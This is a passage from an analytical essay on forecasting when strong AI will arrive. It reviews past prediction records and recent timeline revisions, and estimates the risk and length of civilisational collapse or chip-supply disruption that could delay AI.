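Armstrong and Sotala also examined a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range and the median expert's answer in a survey, and he left the date unchanged if the prediction was about a lesser or greater form of AI.

Experts' predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years. A popular theory holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of the 55 predictions that could test it fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy. The data gave more support to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert. Because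 the two groups' predictions were so similar, Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing.

That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the database never recorded who was an expert. A column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and exactly 62 predictions were marked "expert authority", meaning roughly an appeal to expert intuition without further reasons. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison because they only sometimes gave reasons. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong produced new figures with people sorted by what they do.

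| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although each is small. The people trying to build general AI are the most optimistic, which isn't surprising, because someone who thought it was a century away would probably have chosen other work. AI Impacts (2015), using a cleaned-up version of the data, found that in predictions made since 2000, this group's median date was 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers. It also found that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. People who expect AI soon have more reason to make such statements.

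The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it looks. Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had a similar spread of time horizons to the rest. But a prediction can fail only once its date has passed, so predictions for the distant future could not have been among the 15. Even a perfect match between experts and laypeople would have shown only that the two groups give similar answers, not that experts are useless, since nobody can check the answers until strong AI arrives.

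### Forecasts that have come due

We can already check narrower forecasts. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked participants when a program would beat the human world champion. Of the 43 who answered, one gave the right year, 1997. Thirteen said between 1992 and 1995, twenty-eight said between 1998 and 2056, and one said never. The median answer was somewhere from 1998 to 2009, which is fairly close, but eleven people were at least thirteen years too late. The respondents built chess programs, and their field had made steady, measurable progress for two decades. In 1990, Kurzweil got almost exactly the right year by simply extending the trend.

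Donald Michie's 1973 survey asked when machines would reach adult human-level intelligence. The most common answer was more than fifty years, and machines had not reached it by 2023. MIRI gives the respondents credit, but their prediction was easy to get right because it allowed any date after 2023.

A harder test began in 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers are now known. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3%, and AI experts at 8.6%.

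One such miss proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But superforecasters also gave AI's results on three other tests probabilities of only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000, but this calculation is valid only if the results were independent. The same improvement in language models produced all four, so it is fairer to count them as one large mistake about language models than as four separate ones.

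The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected machines worldwide to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually captured, and green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and the group's median was not clearly more accurate than the rule either.

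Short-range forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares one year's benchmark results with the median forecasts. The median was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems (40% forecast, 40.7% achieved), but too low on simple computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% achieved) and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checks forecasts for 32 milestones, made by 352 AI researchers in 2016, against what had happened six years later, and finds them "just right" overall.

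Forecasters look much worse in the most recent scoring. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
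| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon on METR's tasks | most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

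Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, but he still underestimated how fast it would progress on both benchmarks. Almost everyone was wrong about mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

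Todd attributes part of the error to the way benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady, the odds of a correct answer tend to grow by a constant factor, so a score that starts at 2% and doubles its odds at each step goes to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57% and 72%. A straight line drawn through the first few scores will be far too low a few steps later. Todd was also unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

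Company leaders have a surprisingly good forecasting record. They were too optimistic, but Todd reckons that what they promised in six months generally took between six and eighteen. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows a worse record. Of its five settled predictions, four came from prominent figures who expected too much too soon, including Geoffrey Hinton on the end of radiology and Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so it is a poor sample of what company leaders usually say. Still, Musk's failed forecast is the closest of these to a forecast of strong AI.

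Most of the forecasts that underestimated the pace of AI were about its revenue or its results on mathematics and programming tests. The same forecasters mostly expected, correctly, that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The date strong AI arrives depends on something between how quickly AI passes tests and how quickly it changes the economy.

Superforecasters' records are also weaker evidence here than they seem. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that they could judge events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, but 300 days is a small fraction of the time until 2050. AI systems now match or beat the best humans on such questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that nobody yet knows how well this skill carries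 over to unusual questions. An AI's forecast of when strong AI will arrive would therefore also lack a relevant track record.

### One forecast and its revisions

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its forecasts and explained why, so its record shows how a careful estimate changes with new evidence. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI taking over all coding at the start of 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. This was roughly what the group considered the most likely course of events, not its median forecast. Over the rest of 2025, the group moved its expected dates later.

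In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the measurable parts of the scenario were happening at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that pace, events predicted for the start of 2027, 21 months after the scenario came out, would take about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65) and happen in December 2027. The same calculation moves the end of the scenario to the middle of 2029. They expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly later, which would cause further delay unless AI made up for it.

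Then the dates began to move the other way.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain the April change. METR had published a new version of its measurements, new models had kept up the fast trend, and Kokotajlo now thought horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the estimate of the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. At 4 months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, since a threefold reduction is about 1.6 doublings. So about a third of Kokotajlo's revision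 came from a new opinion about how long a horizon would be enough, which no measurement could have supplied.

In August Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines slightly and wrote that better modelling and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. The group inferred a speed-up of 1.7, to which even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a probability of under 4%. Lifland and colleagues reckoned that this speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas in February events had seemed to be running behind it.

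How much should a surprise like that lower trust in the model? Suppose someone had been 80% sure that the model was roughly right. Suppose too that, if it was badly wrong, a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had a 30% chance. The probability that the model is badly wrong is then

(20% × 30%) / (20% × 30% + 80% × 4%) ≈ 65%.

One observation has turned a fairly trusted model into one that is probably broken. But this conclusion treats the 1.7 figure as certain, and METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If it were 1.3, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2, which should have surprised the group much less.

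A forecaster should worry about repeated revisions in the same direction, not about frequent revision in itself. Today's probability of strong AI by, say, 2040 should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold a year from now, weighted by how likely each is. Anyone who expects to raise the figure next year should therefore raise it today. The forecasting site Metaculus looks bad by this standard. According to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the Metaculus community's date for general AI was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. The AI Futures Project has at least revised its dates in both directions, though every change in 2026 has been towards earlier dates.

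### What more data would settle

Some of the uncertainty is about quantities that people can measure. Another year of results would show whether time horizons are still doubling every few months, and better experiments could establish whether AI speeds up programmers by a few per cent or a factor of four. Forecasts that differ only on these points should converge, but experiments can't reconcile forecasts that predict different milestones.

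Disagreement about a model's structure is harder to deal with, because the decisive evidence may come too late to be useful. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes the main gap in his own forecast. Progress depends on both talent and computing power, and nobody has seen what happens when AI supplies far more talent than the available chips can support. Research might accelerate enormously or fizzle out. FutureSearch's *AI 2027* leans towards the slower answer, arguing that real-world experiments can take weeks, months or years and that the scenario may underestimate this. Observation will eventually settle the question, but strong AI may be only months away by then.

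A model can give the wrong date even if its structure is sound. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of the assumptions in Cotra's model have held up remarkably well, even though its date in the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late. The model's obvious structural omission was AI speeding up its own development. Adding this in 2023 moved the median ten years earlier, to 2043, which still seems late. That feedback had barely begun when progress overtook the forecast, so the error more likely came from the growth rates used as inputs.

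Across LEAP's questions, about half of the total variation in forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If the two halves are equal, the standard deviation of the panel's combined forecast is √2, or about 1.4, times that of a typical member's forecast. One expert's 80% interval is therefore probably too narrow. Even the panel's wider spread doesn't account for mistakes that all its members share, such as the one about mathematics.

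### Too early, then too late

Early enthusiasts predicted AI too soon. The six oldest predictions in the AI Impacts data all put AI less than 30 years away. Since 30 years is the median for the whole set, this would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. The early optimism partly reflects who chose to make public predictions. The seven AI researchers who did so before 2000 gave a median date of 1988, while the most common answer in Michie's survey was some time after 2023.

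Forecasters in the 2020s have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress, whereas the pioneers overestimated it. It would be a mistake to treat these errors as cancelling out, because the pioneers had almost nothing to measure when they guessed the distance to human-level AI, while recent forecasters had good measurements. The recent record is a strong reason to doubt anyone who expects AI to slow down soon without saying why. It is also hard to put much weight on the 1% chance that superforecasters gave in 2022 to the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts in the same tournament gave 9%.

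But the distance is still a guess. Chess programs beat the world champion on schedule in 1997 but were still far from general intelligence, and a model that scores 94% on FrontierMath may also lack something that no current benchmark tests. The recent misses therefore justify moving the early and middle parts of a timeline earlier, by several years for someone who starts from LEAP's spring figures. They are much weaker evidence about the late part, because most of the probability there comes from futures in which AI keeps passing tests but still can't do the whole job.

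## Estimating the chance that civilisation collapses first

Most of the timelines described so far assume that research continues undisturbed. A forecaster who drops that assumption needs an estimate of the chance that civilisation collapses before strong AI arrives, and few have been published. Forecasters have mostly estimated the chances of wars and pandemics that kill a given number of people, and it is hard to infer from a death toll whether AI research would end.

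### Which disasters would stop AI research

Extinction would stop AI research permanently. A civilisational collapse, defined as a worldwide loss of industry, trade and institutions deep enough to end advanced research, would also stop it. A global catastrophe, which kills a large share of humanity, might not. The best-known forecasting tournament defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, which today means over 800 million deaths. According to Astral Codex Ten, probably nothing in recorded history would qualify, because the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20% of humanity but took decades.

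A catastrophe's death toll is a poor measure of the damage it does to research. The Second World War killed about 80 million people, more than 3% of everyone alive, yet engineers built the first electronic computers during it. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity would leave every data centre standing. A war over Taiwan might kill far fewer people and still set AI back by years if it destroyed the factories that make most advanced chips.

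*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses a definition closer to what matters here, covering incidents that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. But people could agree on a war's rough death toll and still disagree about whether it had set civilisation back. That is a good reason for forecasters to count deaths, though anyone interested in AI research still has to estimate how a given number of deaths would affect it.

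### What the 2022 tournament found

The largest set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the same tournament whose participants underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. It ran from June to October 2022. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters and 80 were experts. They first made their own forecasts, then joined teams to debate their reasons and agree on a joint forecast. Afterwards, they could revise their own forecasts. The organisers paid prizes for persuasive arguments. They couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they also rewarded people for correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts.

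The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%.

| Cause of a catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% |
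| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% |

Some of the expert groups were very small. Thirty AI experts answered the question about AI, twelve nuclear experts the one about nuclear weapons, and seven experts on biological risk completed the final survey on pathogens.

Few of the tournament's participants changed their minds during four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will be able to check their forecasts for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. General pessimism could explain that as easily as knowledge of all three subjects. Wording can also greatly affect estimates of small probabilities. When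 the organisers surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody has measured how much less.

Metaculus users were far more pessimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, when asked a similar question about global catastrophe, they estimated a 30% chance in the summer of 2022 and 38% a year later.

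### From a total to a yearly risk

A forecast of 9% by 2100 isn't much use to someone who expects strong AI in 2040. The usual solution is to convert it to a hazard rate, the chance per year that the event happens given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard *h* is the same every year, the chance of getting through *n* years safely is e^(−*hn*). Setting that equal to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the total chance of the event, gives:

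*h* = −ln(1 − *p*) / *n*

From 2022 to 2100 is 78 years. The superforecasters' 9% becomes −ln(0.91)/78, or about 0.12% a year, and the experts' 20% becomes about 0.29%. (Simply dividing 20% by 78 gives 0.26%, which is too low because it spreads the risk over years after the catastrophe has already happened.)

Both rates include catastrophes caused by AI, most of which shouldn't count, because a catastrophe caused by strong AI can't have prevented strong AI from arriving. If the causes of catastrophe are independent, their annual rates add, so a forecaster can subtract the rate for AI. Hadshar's summary of the tournament's AI forecasts puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts, or 0.03% and 0.16% a year. Subtracting these leaves about 0.09% a year for superforecasters and 0.12% for experts.

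So the two groups nearly agree once AI is excluded, although their total estimates differ by more than a factor of two. This calculation somewhat overstates the agreement, because the 20% and the 12% are medians of different groups of experts, and the tournament asked for the total separately from the individual causes. Adding up the figures for nuclear weapons and pathogens instead gives 0.08% for superforecasters and 0.16% for experts. With either method, the gap is much smaller than in the headline figures.

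Subtracting everything under "AI" also removes slightly too much, because a system well short of strong AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping terrorists make a virus. The catastrophe might well delay strong AI.

### Newer forecasts of nuclear war and pandemics

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts, or about 0.25% a year, and 1% among the superforecasters, or about 0.05% a year.

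The superforecasters' answer is hard to reconcile with the tournament, in which superforecasters in 2022 gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050, or about 0.07% a year. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the smaller disaster should be more likely, yet the 2024 group thought it less likely. The two groups had partly different members, and some may have thought the world had become safer, although the war in Ukraine makes that an odd conclusion. More probably, forecasters can't reliably distinguish a hazard of 0.05% from one of 0.1%, and anyone using these numbers should expect errors of at least a factor of two.

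For disease, the threshold matters even more. Samotsvety (2024), a team with a strong forecasting record, put the chance of a natural pandemic on the scale of a million deaths at 22% over ten years. Together with the tournament's superforecaster medians, this estimate shows that the risk falls steeply as severity rises.

| Natural pandemic that kills at least | Approximate chance per year |
|---|---|
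| 1 million people | 2.5% |
| 1% of humanity | 0.05% |
| 10% of humanity | 0.01% |
| all but 5,000 people | 0.00002% |

The figure in the second row is well below the historical rate. Most teams in the tournament thought that plagues killing 1% of humanity had occurred at a rate of about 0.3% a year, then forecast a lower rate because of vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance.

Engineered pathogens have no such record to start from. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model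 had reached it by April 2025.

So by the experts' estimates, the risk may already be several times the baseline. They also thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. In a scenario where AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza, they put the risk at 1.25%. They lowered that to 0.4% if AI companies also prevent users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law makes DNA suppliers screen customers and orders.

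*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research group GovAI, estimates that AI help of a certain strength might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.1% to 0.6%, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase in probability gives about two million deaths per epidemic, or a four-hundredth of the tournament's threshold. An epidemic of that size wouldn't stop AI research, which continued through Covid even though Covid killed many millions of people. The danger to AI research comes from the small chance that someone releases a pathogen much worse than any in the historical record, and these studies provide little evidence about how fast AI is increasing that chance.

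### How many catastrophes would end industry

Nobody has good data on what share of catastrophes would lead to collapse, but superforecasters' estimates suggest that extinction, the worst case, adds very little to the risk. They put the chance of extinction by 2100, meaning fewer than 5,000 people left alive, at 0.074% from nuclear weapons and 0.012% from pathogens. This implies that they expected only about one in fifty nuclear catastrophes to cause extinction. Experts on biological risk gave a much higher estimate of 1% for engineered pathogens, but there were only seven of them.

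Catastrophes short of extinction vary widely in how much they would disrupt AI development. An all-out war between the United States and Russia or China would hit the countries that do most AI research, and it could easily end the industry that AI depends on. A war between India and Pakistan might kill hundreds of millions, many of them through famine, without damaging any leading AI laboratory. Williams and colleagues found that experts divided the risk of a nuclear catastrophe fairly evenly among five possible conflicts, including both of these kinds. However, the threshold for a catastrophe was only 10 million deaths, and the deadliest wars would more often involve the largest arsenals. A pandemic would leave buildings intact, but if it killed a third of the population or made people too frightened to go to work, it could still break the supply chains that keep power stations and factories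 running.

A share between a fifth and a half seems reasonable. Multiplying this share by hazards of 0.08% to 0.16% a year gives a hazard of collapse between about 0.02% and 0.08% a year. This leaves out collapses that begin with fewer deaths, such as one caused by a war that destroys power grids and ports on several continents, so the upper end should be somewhat higher.

### What fallen empires can tell us

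Another way to estimate the hazard is to count how often civilisations have collapsed in the past. In *The Life-Spans of Empires*, Arbesman (2011) found that the lifetimes of 41 ancient empires follow an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. An exponential distribution implies a constant hazard, so an empire that had lasted 500 years was as likely to fall in the next year as one that had lasted 50. In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) found the same type of distribution for 168 empires, with a mean of 298 years.

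A mean of 298 years implies a hazard of 1/298, or 0.34% a year, and a 22% chance that an empire falls between now and 2100. The closeness of this figure to the experts' 20% for a catastrophe is a coincidence, because most of the events in Ciliberti's data were changes of government, sometimes extremely violent ones. The data list each Chinese dynasty as a separate empire, and they include the Third Reich. When a dynasty fell, its subjects often went on farming the same fields under a new ruler, and the end of the Third Reich did not stop work on computers elsewhere.

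In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) dispute that the hazard is constant. They studied hundreds of pre-modern states and found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries or so, then levelled off. They suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and exploitative institutions may gradually weaken a state. The disagreement may come partly from differences in what each dataset counts as a state and when it dates the state's beginning. If the pattern carried over to industrial civilisation, which is a little over two centuries old, the hazard would now be near its peak.

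Ciliberti's rate for empires probably doesn't carry over to a worldwide collapse, which is a different kind of event. Ciliberti explains the constant hazard partly by competition with neighbours that want an empire's land and never stop adapting. A global civilisation has no neighbours, although its parts can destroy each other. At Ciliberti's rate, an empire has a 3.3% chance of falling in a given decade, so if five great powers fell independently, the chance of all five falling in the same decade would be about 1 in 25 million. Practically all the risk of a global collapse therefore comes from shared causes, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, and from failures that spread between countries. Ancient empires had no nuclear weapons, and trade linked them far more loosely.

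Because of those links, Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher, thinks the past is too reassuring. His *Goliath's Curse* (2025) draws on a database of more than 440 societal lifespans over 5,000 years and argues that a collapse today would be worse and last longer than earlier ones. *Collapse for the 99%*, Donald's interview with Kemp, reports his conclusion that past collapses usually benefited most people by freeing them from rulers who had lived off their work. Even those collapses are a bad guide to what would happen to AI research, because a chip factory, unlike a farmer, couldn't do well after one.

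The direct evidence on global collapse is that industrial civilisation has lasted about 250 years without one. The probability of surviving that long is 88% if the annual chance of collapse is 0.05%, 61% if it is 0.2%, and 5% if it is 1.2%. The record is decent evidence against annual chances above 1%, but it is nearly useless for choosing between lower estimates. It may be even weaker evidence than that, because people only make this calculation in civilisations that have survived.

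### Whether the hazard stays constant

Forecasters in the tournament estimated the total risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100, so their forecasts can be used to test whether the hazard is constant. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' medians as 0.85%, 3.85% and 9.05%. Converting each period separately to an annual rate gives 0.11% up to 2030, 0.15% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.11% after that. Most of the increase between 2030 and 2050 comes from AI. Without AI, the rates are roughly 0.11%, 0.12% and 0.08%.

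A constant rate fits these numbers well, but that may reflect the forecasters' method more than the actual risk. Someone with no particular view about the 2070s will probably pick a yearly rate and multiply.

Forecasts that depend on specific events look much less smooth. The experts questioned by Williams and colleagues put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25% and thought it would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, from 5% to 10%. If 5% is the average risk, the risk without an invasion must be about 3.3%, a third of the risk with one. They thought fighting between Russia and NATO was only 5% likely but would triple the risk. They also thought six policies, including a secure crisis hotline between all the nuclear powers, would together halve the risk.

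AI itself may change the hazard more than anything else. If it has made catastrophic engineered pandemics five times as likely, superforecasters' estimate of the total hazard from everything except AI would rise from 0.09% to about 0.13% a year, and the experts' estimate from 0.16% to about 0.31%. The biosecurity experts gave that factor of five for much smaller epidemics, and nobody knows whether it also applies to the largest pandemics. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that experts saw recent progress in AI tools for biology as steady refinement, not fundamental change, though one leading open-source tool for designing proteins had become about ten times faster.

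Rivalry over AI could also make war more likely, particularly if one government believed that another was about to gain a decisive lead. But better AI could speed up vaccine development and help to detect outbreaks or attacks, and it's not obvious which effects will be larger. The risk of collapse seems more likely to rise than fall over the next few years, because a single malicious person or frightened government could put AI to dangerous use, while the protective uses usually depend on institutions adopting them.

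Allowing for all this, 0.05% a year is a sensible central estimate for the hazard of collapse, with a range from 0.02% to 0.2%. Counting from the end of 2026, the chance of a collapse is then:

| By the end of | At 0.02% a year | At 0.05% a year | At 0.2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 2050 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| 2100 | 1.5% | 3.6% | 14% |
| 2150 | 2.4% | 6% | 22% |

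The highest column mostly describes futures in which AI is advancing fast. Strong AI is then also likely to arrive early, so the higher hazard has little time to add up. A 0.2% annual risk of collapse adds up to about 1% over five years, while a 0.05% annual risk adds up to about 3% over sixty years.

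## Estimating how long a collapse would delay AI

A collapse in 2040 could delay strong AI by thirty years or by three thousand, depending mostly on what people still have afterwards. If they lose only the factories that make advanced chips, every other industry can help rebuild them. If they lose electricity and heavy industry across much of the world, they have to restore those first. If they go back to farming or foraging, their descendants will have to repeat a large part of economic history, though with some advantages.

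### Losing the chip factories

War over Taiwan is the most obvious way to lose the chip factories. Most of the world would keep its industry, so it wouldn't be a civilisational collapse, but it is much more likely than one, since the nuclear experts estimated a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion by 2030.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to *Research and Development*, part of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies three bottlenecks in making them: advanced logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory, and CoWoS, a packaging process that joins the processor to the memory. Taiwan is also important for the equipment around the chips. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 partners there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

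After losing Taiwan's factories, chip designers would first turn to Samsung and Intel. They would have to rework each design for a different factory, compete with phone makers for limited capacity, and wait while engineers reduced the share of faulty chips. Building enough new factories would take longer. The most advanced ones need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, practically all of which come from one European company, ASML.

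*Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by the consultancy BCG and the American chip industry's trade association, SIA, estimates that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a much wider range, from other firms catching up with TSMC in 20 months to world production of microprocessors staying at the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

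The estimates differ so much partly because nobody knows how hard it would be to replace TSMC's engineers. Much of the company's advantage reportedly comes from them, including knowledge that only a few of them have. The shorter estimates would be plausible if the engineers escaped to Arizona or Japan. If they died or couldn't leave, foreign companies would have to rediscover by trial and error what they knew.

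Small suppliers could also hold up the rebuilding. BCG and SIA count more than 50 points in the supply chain where one region provides about 65% or more of the world's supply. Worldwide sales of C4F6, a gas used to etch memory chips, were only about $250 million in 2019, but permanently losing one of its three main producers could restrict output of a common type of memory for two to three years.

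The $350 billion figure is now out of date. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026), TSMC alone is investing $265 billion in Arizona, which does not come close to replacing Taiwan's chip production. But rebuilding would no longer start from nothing, since the first Arizona plant was already producing chips by the end of 2025. Three to ten years seems a reasonable range for restoring the supply of advanced chips, with the longer times more likely if the war spreads to South Korea or Japan.

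AI research would lose less time than that, because most existing chips would go on working. By the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to about 17 million of Nvidia's H100s, by Stanford HAI's count, and the United States had more than ten times as many data centres as any other country. Research would be slower, though, because developers have come to depend on rapid growth in computing power: that stock had grown about 340-fold in under four years. A rough formula for the delay is:

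delay to AI = length of shortage × (1 − research speed during the shortage / normal speed)

A five-year shortage during which research runs at 60% of its normal speed delays strong AI by two years, and a fifteen-year shortage at 40% delays it by nine. A forecaster who expects strong AI in 2027 can almost ignore the risk of such delays, but one who expects it in the late 2030s should probably add a year or two to the median for the possibility of war.

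### Losing industry and electricity

A nuclear war or a very deadly pandemic could shut down power stations, ports and factories on several continents. Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, wrote one study on whether the survivors would die out within a generation or so and another on whether their descendants would regain modern technology.

Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere even if half of humanity died, as long as buildings and the climate were unharmed. Some resilience experts think that the world economy would fail if 40% of people died or stopped working, because most industries need parts and materials from abroad. But four billion people would still be alive, and Rodriguez expects them to keep food, water and power systems running in at least some regions. Most of the experts she interviewed agreed.

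If the systems did fail everywhere, survivors would have a grace period of between a year and a decade in which they could live on leftover supplies. Rodriguez's second study, which draws on Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*, describes what they would have to rebuild. Putting its pieces in order, and adding the last step, gives roughly this sequence:

1. Grow enough food without modern machinery and fertiliser to free some people for other work.
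2. Get mechanical power from water wheels, windmills and steam engines, and melt down scrap metal for tools.
3. Attach generators to the wheels and windmills, then connect them with cables and transformers.
4. Produce steel, cement and acids in bulk, which takes a great deal of heat.
5. Restore precision manufacturing, then electronics, and finally advanced chips.

Survivors could take shortcuts through the early steps of rebuilding. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators out of car alternators. Precise metal screws originally took two or three centuries of gradual improvement to develop, but a survivor who salvaged one good lead screw from a workshop could use it to cut many more. Nobody could improvise a modern chip factory, because it needs extremely pure materials and machines that only a handful of companies know how to make.

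No good estimate exists of how long the whole sequence would take, but history suggests some limits. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in fifty years by using technology from countries that had already industrialised. After a collapse, regions that kept their electricity could provide the same help. Without such regions, survivors would be closer to the inventors who opened the first public power stations in the 1880s, about 145 years before today's AI chips. Unlike those inventors, they would know what was possible and have examples to take apart. A delay of 20 to 50 years therefore seems plausible if some industrial regions survive, and 50 to 150 years if none do.

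The number of survivors matters as well as their knowledge, because a chip factory is affordable only if it has a huge market. About 3.7 billion people were alive in 1971, when Intel sold the first microprocessor. If a disaster left 800 million people and their numbers then grew by 2% a year, reaching 3.7 billion would take 77 years. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since most people in 1971 were too poor to buy electronics, and a smaller but richer population could support the industry. Even so, the need for a huge market is a reason to doubt that a few surviving cities could restore chip production within a decade.

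Rodriguez also thinks recovery becomes much harder if it takes longer than a human lifetime, because by then everyone who ran the old systems will have died.

### Whether the survivors would die out

Rodriguez's first study considers three disasters of increasing severity.

| People killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction as a fairly direct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | none | exceedingly unlikely |
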